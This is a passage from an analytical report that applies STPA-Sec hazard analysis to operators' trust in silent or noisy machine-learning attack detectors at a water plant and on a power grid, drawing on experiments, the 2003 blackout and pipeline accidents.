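The boundary between class 1 and class 2 depends on the information in the alert. Thomas's pattern for class 1 requires an input that correctly indicates the context, which here is a pump pushing the concentration above its limit. An alert that names the pump and reports an unusually high dose nearly meets this requirement. An alert that reports only "unusual combination of readings" is true, but an operator could not learn from it that the dose was wrong. The analyst should then also write a class 2 scenario, in which the alert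 is too vague to indicate the overdose. Otherwise the analyst will blame the operator for disbelieving something the alert never made clear.

The operator may also have correct information from elsewhere. Suppose the technician reads a gauge on the disinfectant storage tank once a shift and phones in the result. The gauge is not connected to the detector. The level normally falls by 10 centimetres a shift. This shift it has fallen by 25, although the water flow through the plant was normal. The sensor shows a normal concentration and the detector has raised no alarm. The operator decides that the technician has misread the gauge and leaves the pump on.

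This is a class 1 scenario even though the detector missed the attack. Thomas specifies that class 1 needs only one input that correctly indicates the context, and the others may conflict with it. One prompt for refining class 1 is to consider what a controller may assume when two inputs conflict. Here, the operator assumes the gauge reading is wrong because the sensor and the detector seem to agree.

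Thomas also says that a class 1 scenario should end at the controller's boundary, once the analyst has identified the inputs that would lead to the decision. A class 2 scenario explains why those inputs were wrong. For the tank gauge, the analyst therefore writes a class 1 scenario about how the operator weighed the evidence and a linked class 2 scenario about why the sensor and detector gave no sign of the overdose. Better detection would help with the class 2 scenario. To address the class 1 scenario, the operator needs to know that the gauge is independent of the detector and that the detector is not independent of the sensor.

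The same distinction applies on a transmission grid. An operator who sees a falsified line reading and no alert may leave an overloaded line alone, which is class 2. If staff in a neighbouring control room phone to report the true load, and the operator still leaves the line alone because they trust the silent detector instead, that is class 1.

### Where to record trust

Neither the handbook nor Thomas's slides have a separate place for trust. The analyst can record it as a belief in the process model, as a rule in the control algorithm, or as a change in either over time:

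- **Belief:** the operator believes that the detector would have raised an alert during an overdose.
- **Rule:** the operator dismisses any alert that arrives while the disinfectant reading is normal.
- **Change:** after six months of false alerts, the operator stops ordering hand samples in response to them.

To decide whether the flaw is in the operator's belief or in the rule the operator follows, the analyst can ask whether the operator would act differently after learning the truth. If the operator would order a sample on learning that the detector misses most attacks of this kind, the belief is mistaken. If the operator already knows this and still does nothing, the problem is in the control algorithm.

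An operator can have accurate beliefs about alerts and still follow an unsafe rule for responding to them. At the water plant, about one alert in 26 is true, so an operator who expects the next one to be false is probably right. Dismissing it is still unsafe. Alerts arrive only about once every two days, so taking a hand sample for each would be modest work compared with the harm from a missed overdose. More accurate statistics would not help this operator, and might even make dismissing alerts seem more reasonable.

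Rules can also come from the plant's written procedures. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, a flight crew sees a fault indication for the automatic brake unit but does not switch the unit off, because the procedures do not include that step. The crew may understand the fault, so an analyst who recorded only beliefs would miss this cause.

Changes over time are easy to miss because an analysis usually describes the system on one particular day. The handbook does allow for a control algorithm that starts out adequate and becomes inadequate. Thomas adds several ways a process model can go out of date. A controller may fail to update it, update it too late, or stop updating it too soon. The controller may also start with a default belief and keep it until some input contradicts it. For example, an operator who starts a shift assuming that the plant is normal gets no contradicting input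 from a silent detector.

A loss scenario that involves a change in trust should specify what changed and how to detect it. For example, "The operator loses trust in the detector" is too vague to check, whereas the plant's records could confirm or refute "Operators took a sample after nearly every alert in the first month and after few in the sixth."

The choice also affects the security analysis. A belief about the detector leads the analyst to ask who could falsify the information behind that belief. A rule leads the analyst to ask whether an attacker could alter a written procedure or encourage a bad habit, for instance by causing enough false alerts that operators start dismissing them all.

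### Workload, fatigue and time pressure

An operator with the right beliefs and a sound rule may still make a mistake when exhausted. In *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework for Risk and Requirements in Critical Infrastructure*, Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues (2026) argue that safety methods, including STPA-Sec, often simplify human contributions or treat them as stable. They add performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as workload, fatigue, time pressure and training that make errors more or less likely.

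In Thron and colleagues' procedure, the analyst breaks the operator's work into tasks and identifies the conditions affecting each one. The analyst then identifies the kind of error those conditions encourage, such as forgetting a step, misapplying a rule or misjudging an unfamiliar situation, links each error to an unsafe control action, and derives a requirement from it. Thron and colleagues compare three states of the system (normal, degraded by a cyberattack, and degraded for a prolonged period) and do not estimate error probabilities.

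In their example, an operator receives many alarms at once during a suspected intrusion. Security alerts look the same as operational ones, and the operator must decide whether the cause is a fault or an attack. In the normal state, workload is moderate and the number of alarms is manageable. In the degraded state, both are high and time is short. If this continues, the operator tires, checks less, misinterprets the alarms and starts the incident response too late. The resulting requirement is a display that prioritizes security-critical alerts, makes them look different from other alerts and forces the operator to acknowledge them.

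Thron and colleagues call the example a proof of concept and leave testing in real operations to future research. It shows how an analyst could include workload in a scenario, but provides no evidence of how strongly workload affects what operators do or whether the proposed display would help.

The criticism of STPA-Sec is fair about what analysts may leave out, but less fair about the limits of the method itself. The handbook says that training, procedures and past experience shape a person's decisions, and it mentions a controller that ignores correct feedback because it is busy with another task. Thron and colleagues add a procedure that makes the analyst consider how these conditions change during an attack.

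The three states fit some trust scenarios better than others. The procedure lists reliance on automation among the conditions that affect performance, but the example concentrates on workload, alarms and time pressure, which rise after the attack begins. An operator can lose confidence in a noisy detector over months of normal operation before any attack. If the detector is silent and the screens look normal, the operator's workload may not rise during an attack, and an analyst who looked only for signs of strain would conclude that the operator was performing well. The scenario needs to include the operator's past experience with the detector as well as the conditions on the shift.

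### Operators in published analyses

Thron and colleagues' example includes an attacker and an overloaded operator, but they do not say that the alerts come from a learned model. Four other analyses (two from MIT, one on water treatment and one on a nuclear reactor's displays) cover other parts of the problem, but none combines a learned detector, an operator's trust in it and an attacker.

Of the MIT studies, Khan and Madnick's *Cybersafety* comes closest to a power-grid control room. It examines how an attack on the automatic voltage regulator at a small power plant with a 21-megawatt gas turbine could destroy the generator within seconds. Khan and Madnick treat the operator as a controller with a mental model that an attacker can exploit. In one scenario, false feedback leads the operator to believe that a working regulator has malfunctioned. The operator then enables manual override,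 which the attacker needs in order to do damage. Management's emphasis on keeping the plant running makes the operator more likely to try to fix the problem without telling an engineer.

Here the operator loses trust in a trustworthy machine, so simply advising operators to be more sceptical of automation would make the scenario more likely. Khan and Madnick recommend giving the operator the generator's voltage through a channel independent of the feedback that an attacker might falsify. In another scenario, someone alters the voltage settings in the operating procedure, and the control room has no paper copy to compare it with. The operator could then have correct beliefs about the generator but follow an altered procedure.

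A later MIT study with the same method, *Protecting Chiller Systems from Cyberattack Using a Systems Thinking Approach* (2022), comes closer to describing reliance on a detector. In one scenario, an operator at a plant that supplies chilled water to buildings downloads a malicious file, wrongly believing that the company's IT controls would have blocked anything dangerous. The operator takes the absence of a block as evidence of safety, much as the water-plant operator might with an empty alert list. According to the study, night-shift operators also have less oversight. In one case, the researchers found that night-shift operators had installed films, music and games from suspicious sites on the control system to relieve boredom.

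For a different scenario, in which an attacker tampers with sensor readings, the chiller study recommends intrusion detection and independent checks, such as measuring the compressor's power use. A plant that added intrusion detection would need to repeat part of the analysis, because the detector would add feedback to the control structure and someone might trust that feedback too much or too little.

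In place of written causes, Simone, Nakhal Akel and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking in Systems, Sifting Through Simulations*, use a computer model. They demonstrate the method on a hypothetical plant that turns seawater into drinking water. After identifying the unsafe control actions, they build a simulation and measure how well the system withstands attacks. Their general equation for a controller is:

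control action = C(PM(FB(t)))

FB(t) is the feedback at time t, PM is the process model that it updates, and C is the rule that turns the process model into an action. An attack can change the feedback to:

attacked feedback = f₁(t) + f₂(t) × FB(t + f₃(t))

The term f₁ adds a false value, f₂ scales the true one, and f₃ shifts it in time. The modeller sets f₁ and f₂ to zero to represent feedback that never arrives.

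This suits an automatic dosing controller, and it reproduces the ambiguity of an empty alert list, because if an alert counts as 1 and no alert as 0, a blocked alert and a quiet plant both give 0. Trust is harder to represent. C in the equation does not change with time, so the modeller would need either a different C for an operator who has become used to false alerts or a process model that includes the detector's past record. The simulation could then estimate the damage from a late response, but someone would still have to find out how late operators respond.

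Chen, Dinh and colleagues (2022) make the strongest simplification in *Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip*, which analyses displays that help operators decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor. For their case study, they assume that the operator makes the wrong decision if the display gives wrong information or does not trigger the correct alarm. They acknowledge that misinformation does not always cause an operator to fail, and that measuring its effect would require a separate study of human reliability. Their model approximates the system in the APR1400 reactor and treats each alarm as a simple comparison with a set limit.

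This assumption is cautious for finding dangerous faults in a display, because it does not rely on the operator noticing the error. It also covers unwarranted compliance, where a false alarm may lead the operator to shut down the reactor unnecessarily, losing output. But because the model bases the operator's decisions solely on the data, it cannot represent an operator who disbelieves a true alarm. An analyst who used the assumption for the water plant could write the class 2 scenarios, but not the class 1 scenarios in which the operator dismisses a true alert or a correct gauge reading.

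## Scenarios in which operators trust a silent detector

Before the water plant bought its machine-learning detector, night-shift operators ordered a hand sample about once a shift because they had no other check on the disinfectant sensor. A year after the purchase, most of them order one only after an alert or a customer's complaint. No manager decided on this change, and the written procedure still leaves hand samples to the operator's judgement.

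An attacker lowers the disinfectant dose, and from 01:00 the water leaving the plant contains too little disinfectant. The screen still shows a normal concentration, and the detector raises no alert. At 02:00 the operator checks the screens, sees nothing unusual and sends the technician to repair a pump at the far end of the site. The laboratory finds the low concentration in its routine test at 07:00, six hours after under-treated water began leaving the plant.

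### The scenario in STPA-Sec form

An analyst could record the night like this:

1. **Unsafe control action:** the operator does not order a hand sample while the sensor shows a normal concentration and the true one is below its lower limit.
2. **Belief:** the concentration is normal, and the detector would have raised an alert if it were not.
3. **Feedback:** a normal reading on the screen and an empty alert list.
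4. **Reasons for the feedback:** the sensor reading is false, and the detector is silent for one of several possible reasons.
5. **Change over time:** operators have ordered fewer samples since the plant bought the detector.
6. **Result:** water leaves the plant with too little disinfectant until someone tests it for another reason.

In Thomas's classification this is a class 2 scenario, because nothing the operator received indicated the underdose. The operator contributed to this by not ordering a hand sample, which would have shown the true concentration and was the only feedback that did not depend on the sensor. The analyst should link this scenario to a second unsafe control action, the operator's failure to switch to manual while automatic dosing keeps the concentration outside its limits, and list the missing sample as one of its causes.

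The detector counts as a cause only if operators ordered fewer samples after the plant bought it. If they had never ordered samples at night, they would have missed the underdose with or without a detector. The plant can check whether sampling fell by comparing its records from before and after the purchase.

The attacker gains time. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) write in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* that an attack can succeed only if the operators believe they have no need to intervene. This is a fair description of the water plant, where the harm grows with every hour that the operator leaves the dose unchanged, but it is too strong for an attack like the one Khan and Madnick studied, which could destroy a generator within seconds, before anyone could react.

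### Reasons for the silence

"The detector raised no alert" is an incomplete explanation because several different conditions produce an empty alert list. If the display shows only readings and alerts, the operator would see the same thing under every condition in this table.

| Reason for the silence | What the detector is doing | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| There is no attack | Scoring true readings | A hand sample that agrees with the sensor |
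| The attack is outside what the detector learned to recognise | Scoring readings that contain signs of the attack, but not reacting to them | A hand sample |
| The detector has stopped | Nothing | A status indicator |
| Something has cut its data feed | Scoring old readings, or none | The time of the last reading it received |
| Someone has falsified its data feed | Scoring readings that contain no sign of the attack | A hand sample |

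Better training could help a detector catch an attack outside what it has learned, but it cannot help against a falsified feed in which all the readings are false and agree with one another, because the data then contain no evidence of the attack. If only the concentration reading is false, the detector still receives the pump's true speed, and engineers could train it to treat the low speed as a sign that something is wrong.

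An attacker need not cause every part of the scenario. The detector may have stopped working after a routine software update, weeks before anyone tampered with the dosing.

Operators themselves have raised the possibility of an attack on the detector. In *System-Aware Cybersecurity*, Beling, Horowitz and colleagues (2016) describe trials with military drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base. A monitor called Sentinel looked for illogical behaviour, such as a drone changing its route without being commanded to, and reported suspected attacks to the pilots. The pilots asked how they would know that Sentinel itself was not under attack, a question the researchers had not anticipated.

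A hand sample would reveal the underdose in all the attack cases, but the operator would still not know why the detector was silent. The reason matters for the next shift because a stopped detector will also miss the next attack.

### What an hour of silence is worth

Even a good detector's silence is weaker evidence than it seems when the attacker can choose the attack. Take a better detector than in the earlier examples and a plant that attackers target less often. An attack is under way in one hour out of 10,000, the detector raises an alert in 90 percent of attack hours, and it raises a false one in 1 percent of normal hours. With B for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the probability of an attack during a silent hour is:

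B × (1 − H) / (B × (1 − H) + (1 − B) × (1 − F))

The numerator is 0.0001 × 0.10, or 0.00001. The denominator is that plus 0.9999 × 0.99, or about 0.99. The probability of an attack is roughly 1 in 99,000, so after an hour of silence an attack is about ten times less likely than it was before the operator looked at the alert list.

Suppose attackers always use the kind of attack they know the detector detects least often. If the hit rate for that kind is 5 percent, the numerator becomes 0.0001 × 0.95, and the probability of an attack during a silent hour is about 1 in 10,400.

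| Case | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of an attack in a silent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of average difficulty | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1 in 99,000 |
| Attacks chosen because the detector rarely catches them | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,400 |
| Detector stopped | 0 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attacks that never raise an alert | 0 | 0.01 | 1 in 9,900 |

In the last case, an attack is very slightly more likely when the detector is silent, because normal operation occasionally triggers a false alert and these attacks never trigger an alert.

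A detector tested on 20 kinds of attack might catch 19 kinds about 94.5 percent of the time and the remaining kind 5 percent of the time. The vendor could truthfully quote the average, 90 percent, to a plant whose attackers use the kind that the detector usually misses. The average would describe the plant's protection only if attackers picked a kind at random. The buyer needs to know the worst result as well as the average, and even the worst result covers only the attacks that the vendor tested.

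A detector's errors in successive hours are unlikely to be independent, because whatever kept it silent at 02:00 is probably still there at 03:00. An operator may therefore overestimate how much several silent hours add to the evidence from one. If the errors were independent, a detector that catches an attack in 90 percent of hours would have one chance in ten billion of missing it for ten hours in a row. But if the detector never raises an alert for an attack, ten silent hours are no better evidence than one that the attack is absent.

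The operators used to order a sample once a shift, when the chance of an attack in any given hour was 1 in 10,000. If that was worth doing, the fall to 1 in 10,400 did not justify stopping.

### Experiments on reliance

People check less when they have a good detector. In *Trust and Complacency in Cyber Security*, Cain (2016) had 101 first-year psychology students look for attacks in a list of network events, about 13 percent of which were anomalous. The students could click on any event for more detail, and they had a printed list of alerts from a simulated intrusion detection system. The system missed 2.75 percent of the anomalous events for one group and 40 percent for the other. Training slides told each group how reliable its system was.

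Students with the reliable system averaged about 188 clicks, compared with 397 for those with the unreliable one. Cain calls this complacency, but checking a good detector less often is partly sensible, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they told attacks from normal events. The water-plant operators could defend their habits the same way. Because their detector is good on average, they take fewer samples, including during the rare attack it misses.

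Surprisingly, in a questionnaire afterwards, students with the reliable system reported less trust in it than students with the unreliable system reported in theirs, with average scores of 14.3 and 18.8, although they checked its work less. Cain had expected trust to explain the link between reliability and checking, but found no support for that. One suggested reason is that students with the unreliable system spent longer on the task, which gave trust more time to form. Another is that some students may not have understood that the detection system and the event list were separate.

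There are other reasons to be careful with this result. The students had nothing to lose by missing an attack, and the system never failed unexpectedly, so the experiment does not show how they would have coped if it had. Cain quotes a training slide for the 60 percent group that gives the expected result of relying on the alerts alone as 387 attacks found and 39 missed. That is a miss rate of 9 percent, so these students may have thought their system was better than it was.

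*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) also found a gap between stated trust and reliance. In each of 392 trials, participants rated their trust in an AI system and chose whether to reject its help, accept it subject to verification, or delegate the task completely. Participants generally delegated more when they reported higher trust, but they kept some control in 79.3 percent of the high-trust trials by verifying the AI's work or rejecting its help. To find out how far operators rely on a detector, a plant would learn more from counting the hand samples they take than from asking how much they trust it.

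Those participants had to make a choice in every trial, whereas an empty alert list does not require the operator to choose anything. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI that advises doctors, calls this a passive position, in which the doctor has no recommendation to evaluate or resist. It proposes the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating the absence of an alert as positive evidence of safety, whether or not the doctor knows how often the system misses something. It also predicts that this habit will become more dangerous as trust in such systems grows. These are theoretical proposals, but they fit a study of doctors assisted by an AI detector.

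In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a small camera and doctors read the images. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* reports that readers missed 211 of 1,550 lesions when they worked alone and only 18 when an AI model marked suspicious areas. But when they used the model, they found no lesions that it had left unmarked. For patients this was still a large improvement, but an attacker, unlike a lesion, can adapt to the detector and would aim for the cases it leaves unmarked, where the readers in this study found nothing.

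Software developers show a similar pattern with AI agents that write code for them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to do with such an agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily found the defects that caused a visible failure but often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident. They did check the code, but their checks were often too general to expose the defect, and some participants saw evidence of it and misread it. The operator who looks through all the screens at 02:00 is making a similarly general check. It takes effort and feels like vigilance, but it cannot reveal a false reading that appears on every screen.

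People do not always over-rely on AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed each case after a first opinion from a person or an AI system. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given that opinion than if a person had. However, a wrong opinion could be a missed cancer or a needless recall, and only correcting a missed cancer resembles noticing what a silent detector missed. The second readers also had to examine every case, as the water-plant operators effectively did when they took a sample every shift.

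### Suspicious operators

An experiment with 32 air-force officers suggests that making operators more suspicious, so that they trust a silent detector less, could backfire. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) had the officers supervise an unmanned ground vehicle in eight scenarios. A Sentinel monitor was supposed to warn them of attacks, but in some scenarios it missed one and in others it raised a false alert. Beling and colleagues add that the vehicle was a remote-controlled truck and that the missions ranged from training in the United States to a conflict in the Middle East.

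Higher suspicion was associated with worse joint performance by the officer and machine, measured by how desirable the officer's decision was and how long it took. Beling and colleagues presented similar early findings, in which false alarms and missed attacks both increased as suspicion rose.

The scenarios with an attack and no alert come closest to the night at the water plant. The officers became more suspicious even though Sentinel gave no alert, and they looked for more information. They took longer to respond and disagreed widely about what to do. Gay and colleagues classed 21.9 percent of the responses as over-reliance and another 17.2 percent as less desirable. When Sentinel raised a false alert, 95.3 percent of responses were highly desirable. These percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 61 responses out of 64, the total that 32 officers would give in two scenarios of each kind, so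 the samples are small.

The experiment does not show that suspicion made the officers perform badly. Gay and colleagues did not instruct some officers to be suspicious and others to be trusting, and a confusing situation could have both raised suspicion and slowed the response. The officers who were suspicious during a missed attack were right, but they had difficulty turning that suspicion into a good decision. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018), by members of the same research team, reports that operators without dedicated preparation do not respond promptly or dependably even when the monitor has detected an attack.

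General suspicion could do harm at the water plant too, because an operator who distrusts everything might stop dosing that was correct. Suspicion is also hard to keep up. Kim and colleagues planned a follow-up with an attack in six of its 12 scenarios, which gives participants good reason to stay wary, but an operator who expects one attack hour in 10,000 has no such reason. It would be more useful for the operator to doubt the detector only in certain conditions. The operator should know when its silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and should have a quick way to check. Taking a sample by hand provides that check without changing the dose.

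### The blackout of August 2003

For over an hour on 14 August 2003, a silent alarm system falsely reassured operators in a power-grid control room. A blackout that day hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found no evidence that malicious actors caused or contributed to the blackout. The alarms were conventional and used no machine learning. They reported when a measurement crossed a limit or a piece of equipment changed state.

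Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software stalled at the Ohio control centre of the utility FirstEnergy, and operators received no more alarms. The utility had no separate alarm to warn them of such a failure. Most of the control system still collected valid measurements, so operators could have searched the screens by hand for signs of trouble, but they did not know they needed to. The task force wrote that they should no longer have assumed that "not getting alarms meant that system conditions were still safe and unchanging".

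At 14:27 a high-voltage line touched a tree, disconnected and then reconnected. A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, saw this at its own end of the line and phoned FirstEnergy five minutes later. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm or log entry for the event and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. The operator made the same mistake as someone who trusts a silent detector over the technician's reading of the tank gauge. Between 15:05 and 15:42, that line and two others went out of service after touching overgrown trees, and each loss pushed more power on to the remaining lines. The wider blackout began a few minutes after 16:00.

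The alarm failure at FirstEnergy left many clues, but they were scattered and no one person had them all. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring as gathering cues until they justify stepping in, and observes that it suffers when the cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. At FirstEnergy, remote terminals stopped working, and a technician reported one of them. Some control room charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a straight line at the last valid value, and investigators found no sign that any operator noticed. The IT staff knew that two servers had failed, because the system paged them automatically, but they did not tell the control room.

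At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server. Diagnostics showed that all the expected processes were running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm software was still frozen. They did not check with the operators, who first told them about the missing alarms at 15:42. A status indicator that showed only whether the software was running would have been just as misleading.

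NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a separate report by the grid's reliability council, attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided or failed to do, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. An STPA analyst would agree that the software failure alone does not explain the blackout. The utility had let trees grow into the lines, its IT staff and operators were not sharing what they knew, and its operators had no routine for working without alarms.

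FirstEnergy's operators had a chance of noticing that their alarms had gone silent. Alarms are common in a grid control room on a busy summer afternoon, and the task force counts their absence among the clues that the operators missed. A good learned detector offers no such clue, because it is usually silent. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent an hour, the water plant would normally see an alert about once every four days. A working detector would go a full day without an alert 79 percent of the time, and the silence would have to last more than 12 days before its probability fell to 5 percent. A detector with fewer false alerts could be out of action for even longer before anyone found the silence strange.

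## Scenarios in which operators disbelieve a noisy detector

Daily alerts from the water plant's detector would show the operators that it was running, but if nearly all the alerts were false, the operators would learn to dismiss them. An attacker would then no longer need to avoid triggering the detector.

Suppose the chance of a false alarm in any given hour rises to 10 percent at the start of summer. Customers are using more water than in the months covered by the training data, so the pumps run in combinations that were rare then. The detector raises about 17 false alerts a week, all worded "unusual combination of readings".

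At first the operators order a hand sample after every alert. Every sample is normal, and the technicians complain about the night-time calls. One operator notices that the on-screen disinfectant reading was also normal each time and starts checking the reading instead of ordering a sample. The other operators soon do the same.

| Week | Alerts | Hand samples ordered in response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 |
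| 3 | 16 | 9 |
| 5 | 18 | 2 |
| 7 | 17 | 0 |

At 02:20 one night in the eighth week, an attacker pushes the disinfectant concentration above its upper limit. The attacker has also falsified the sensor's signal, so the screen shows a normal concentration. The detector still receives the pump's true speed, which is too high for the flow, and raises an alert at its 03:00 check. The operator looks at the disinfectant reading, finds it normal and acknowledges the alert. The same thing happens at 04:00 and 05:00. The laboratory finds the overdose in its routine test at 07:00.

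### The belief, the rule and the unsafe control action

An analyst could record the scenario as follows:

1. **Unsafe control action:** the operator does not order a hand sample while the sensor shows a normal concentration and the true one is above its upper limit.
2. **Belief:** the alert is false, like all the others that summer.
3. **Rule:** acknowledge an alert without further checks if the disinfectant reading is normal.
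4. **Feedback:** a true alert and a false disinfectant reading.
5. **Reasons for the feedback:** the attacker has falsified the sensor's signal but not the pump's speed, and the true alert has the same wording as the false ones.
6. **Change over time:** operators sampled after every alert in the first week and after none in the seventh.
7. **Result:** overdosed water leaves the plant until the laboratory's routine test.

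The operators changed their rule weeks before the attack, but the unsafe control action occurs only on the night of the attack. Their earlier dismissals were not unsafe in STPA's sense, because acknowledging an alert without taking a sample does no harm while the concentration is within its limits. In Thomas's classification, the missing sample is a class 2 scenario until the true alert arrives at 03:00 and a class 1 scenario after that. Because the alert is so vague, the analyst should also keep a class 2 scenario for the later hours.

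The new rule defeats the purpose of the detector because operators who follow it dismiss alerts in the cases where the detector is most useful, when the disinfectant reading looks normal but something else does not fit. If that reading left its limits, an ordinary alarm would go off.

Operators in a grid control room could also learn to dismiss alerts. Suppose a detector raises an alert whenever measurements along a line disagree, which happens almost every time crews switch equipment for maintenance. The operators learn to blame the switching. If an attacker falsifies the reading for an overloaded line while crews are at work nearby, the operator blames the switching for the true alert too and does not order a change in generation.

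### False alerts that an attacker provokes

Summer demand is enough to explain the water plant's false alerts, but an attacker could have caused some of them. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a 2020 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), raised this possibility early. It describes research in which small disturbances to an industrial system's data produced many false alarms without changing the process. According to CSET, defenders would probably respond by making the detector less sensitive or ignoring it, and attackers could then take advantage. The brief does not present this reaction as something the researchers measured. CSET's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* mentions a similar tactic, in which attackers undermine defenders' trust in security software by causing it to label legitimate files as malware.

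When an attacker provokes an alert by tampering with the plant's data, the dose is normal but the tampering is real. The operator takes a hand sample, finds normal water and records a false alert. The table of unsafe control actions for the operator includes not calling security while an attacker is altering the dosing or its readings, so an operator who closes the alert after a normal sample may already have made a mistake. Provoking alerts is also risky for the attacker, because each one gives the plant a chance to discover the intrusion. An attacker can avoid that risk by waiting for ordinary false alerts to wear down the operators.

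### Muting, retuning and explaining away

Operators can also switch a noisy detector off. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* cites the loss of a trawler off Scotland in 2016. The crew had turned off the flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them, and three fishermen drowned when the vessel flooded. If an operator at the water plant muted the detector at night, the morning shift would find an empty alert list. Unless someone mentioned the muting at handover, the morning operator might take the empty list to mean that nothing had gone wrong overnight.

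Staff may instead mute only the alerts that annoy them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied this in SigmaHQ, a public collection of hand-written rules for detecting attacks on computers. When a rule produces too many false alerts, its maintainers can add an exclusion, which stops the rule from alerting in a particular circumstance. Over nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long even in rules that were the collection's only way to detect a given technique. Each exclusion may have been reasonable at the time, but nobody had the job of checking later whether it was still needed.

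A learned detector has no such list of written rules, but a plant can ignore its alerts about one troublesome pump or retrain it on the weeks that produced the false alerts. Either change could outlast the conditions that prompted it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1 percent of exclusions based on a file's location or name. An analyst at the water plant should likewise ask whether an attacker could make an attack resemble the conditions the plant has chosen to ignore.

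Raising the threshold is less drastic than muting, but it also makes the detector miss more attacks. The control engineer makes this decision, perhaps after complaints from the operators, so the analyst should examine it as the engineer's control action. If nobody tells the operators how far the hit rate has fallen, they may think the quieter detector is a better one.

In the third scenario, staff believe something unusual has happened but blame the equipment. They are often right, so the explanation is persuasive during an attack. The detectors tested on a water-treatment testbed in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) raised no false alarms during normal operation, but they could not distinguish a natural cause from an attack. Even a detector with few false alarms can therefore leave staff to work out the cause.

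In June 2017, attackers disabled a safety controller at a Saudi petrochemical plant, causing an outage. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports that the investigation covered mechanical and engineering causes but not cybersecurity, and concluded that the equipment had malfunctioned. The plant resumed operation, and in August the attackers disrupted six controllers. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response to the August attack, says that the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, blamed the June outage on a mechanical failure. But Schneider says that the plant sent it the main processors after a loss of power had cleared their memory, and that its laboratory found no fault. If Schneider is right, the outage remained unexplained, which was a good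 reason to look for another cause.

In two pipeline accidents, neither involving an attacker or a machine-learning detector, control-room staff explained away true alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) examines a leak off California in October 2021. Company procedure required controllers to shut down and isolate the pipeline if the system indicated a leak. They received eight leak alarms but treated them as false and kept restarting the pumps, stopping them for good only after about 14 hours. About 34 barrels escaped in the first five minutes after the first alarm, out of an estimated total of 588.

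The controllers disbelieved the alarms partly because unusually large amounts of water had entered the pipeline that day, and they thought it was upsetting the measurements. The leak detection system also placed the leak at the platform, where crew members looked for oil and found none. The pipeline had a history of alarms for lost communications, and the day-shift controller assumed that the first leak alarm was another of these because "it happens to us all the time". NTSB found no correlation between the two kinds of alarm, but the controller's experience with communications alarms had apparently made the leak alarm less believable. The investigators blamed the controllers' response mainly on insufficient training.

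The other accident was the rupture of an Enbridge pipeline at Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. According to the NTSB, the pipeline ruptured during a planned shutdown, and the control-room staff attributed the alarms to a vapour bubble in a partly filled pipe. They kept to this explanation for more than 17 hours, although the land around the rupture was fairly flat and much less oil was coming out of the pipeline than they were pumping in. They restarted the pipeline twice, and these restarts accounted for 81 percent of the oil released. A supervisor had just approved a third restart when a gas utility worker reported oil on the ground.

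### What an alert is worth

Before the summer, the water plant's detector had a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and an attack was under way in one hour out of 10,000. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of an attack during an hour with an alert was:

0.0001 × 0.90 / (0.0001 × 0.90 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.0089

About one in 112 alerts would be true, and the detector would raise about 88 false alerts a year. At the summer's false-alarm rate of 0.10, only one in 1,112 alerts would be true, and the detector would raise 876 false alerts a year.

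If five operators shared the shifts equally, each would get about 18 false alerts a year at the lower rate, and one true alert about every six years. Attacks that last several hours produce true alerts in clusters, so many operators would wait longer for one. An operator could easily conclude from experience that the alerts were worthless.

The alerts are still informative. At the lower false-alarm rate, an alert makes an attack about 89 times as likely as it was before, and an hour without one makes it about a tenth as likely. Even in summer, when the detector is noisier, an alert makes an attack about nine times as likely. If the old routine sample once a shift was worth taking, a sample after an alert is even more worthwhile.

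Repeated alerts are harder to interpret. If the detector's errors were independent from hour to hour, two alerts in a row at the lower false-alarm rate would raise the probability of an attack to about 45 percent. But a hot afternoon can cause several false alerts in a row, so the second alert may add little evidence of an attack. The operator who dismissed the alerts at 04:00 and 05:00 could have made this argument, but it would have been less convincing at night, when demand for water is usually low.

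### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Operators are right to ignore an alert if responding would cost more than it could be expected to save. With P for the probability that the alert is true, D for the harm that a response would prevent during an attack, and C for the cost of responding, a response is worthwhile when:

P × D > C

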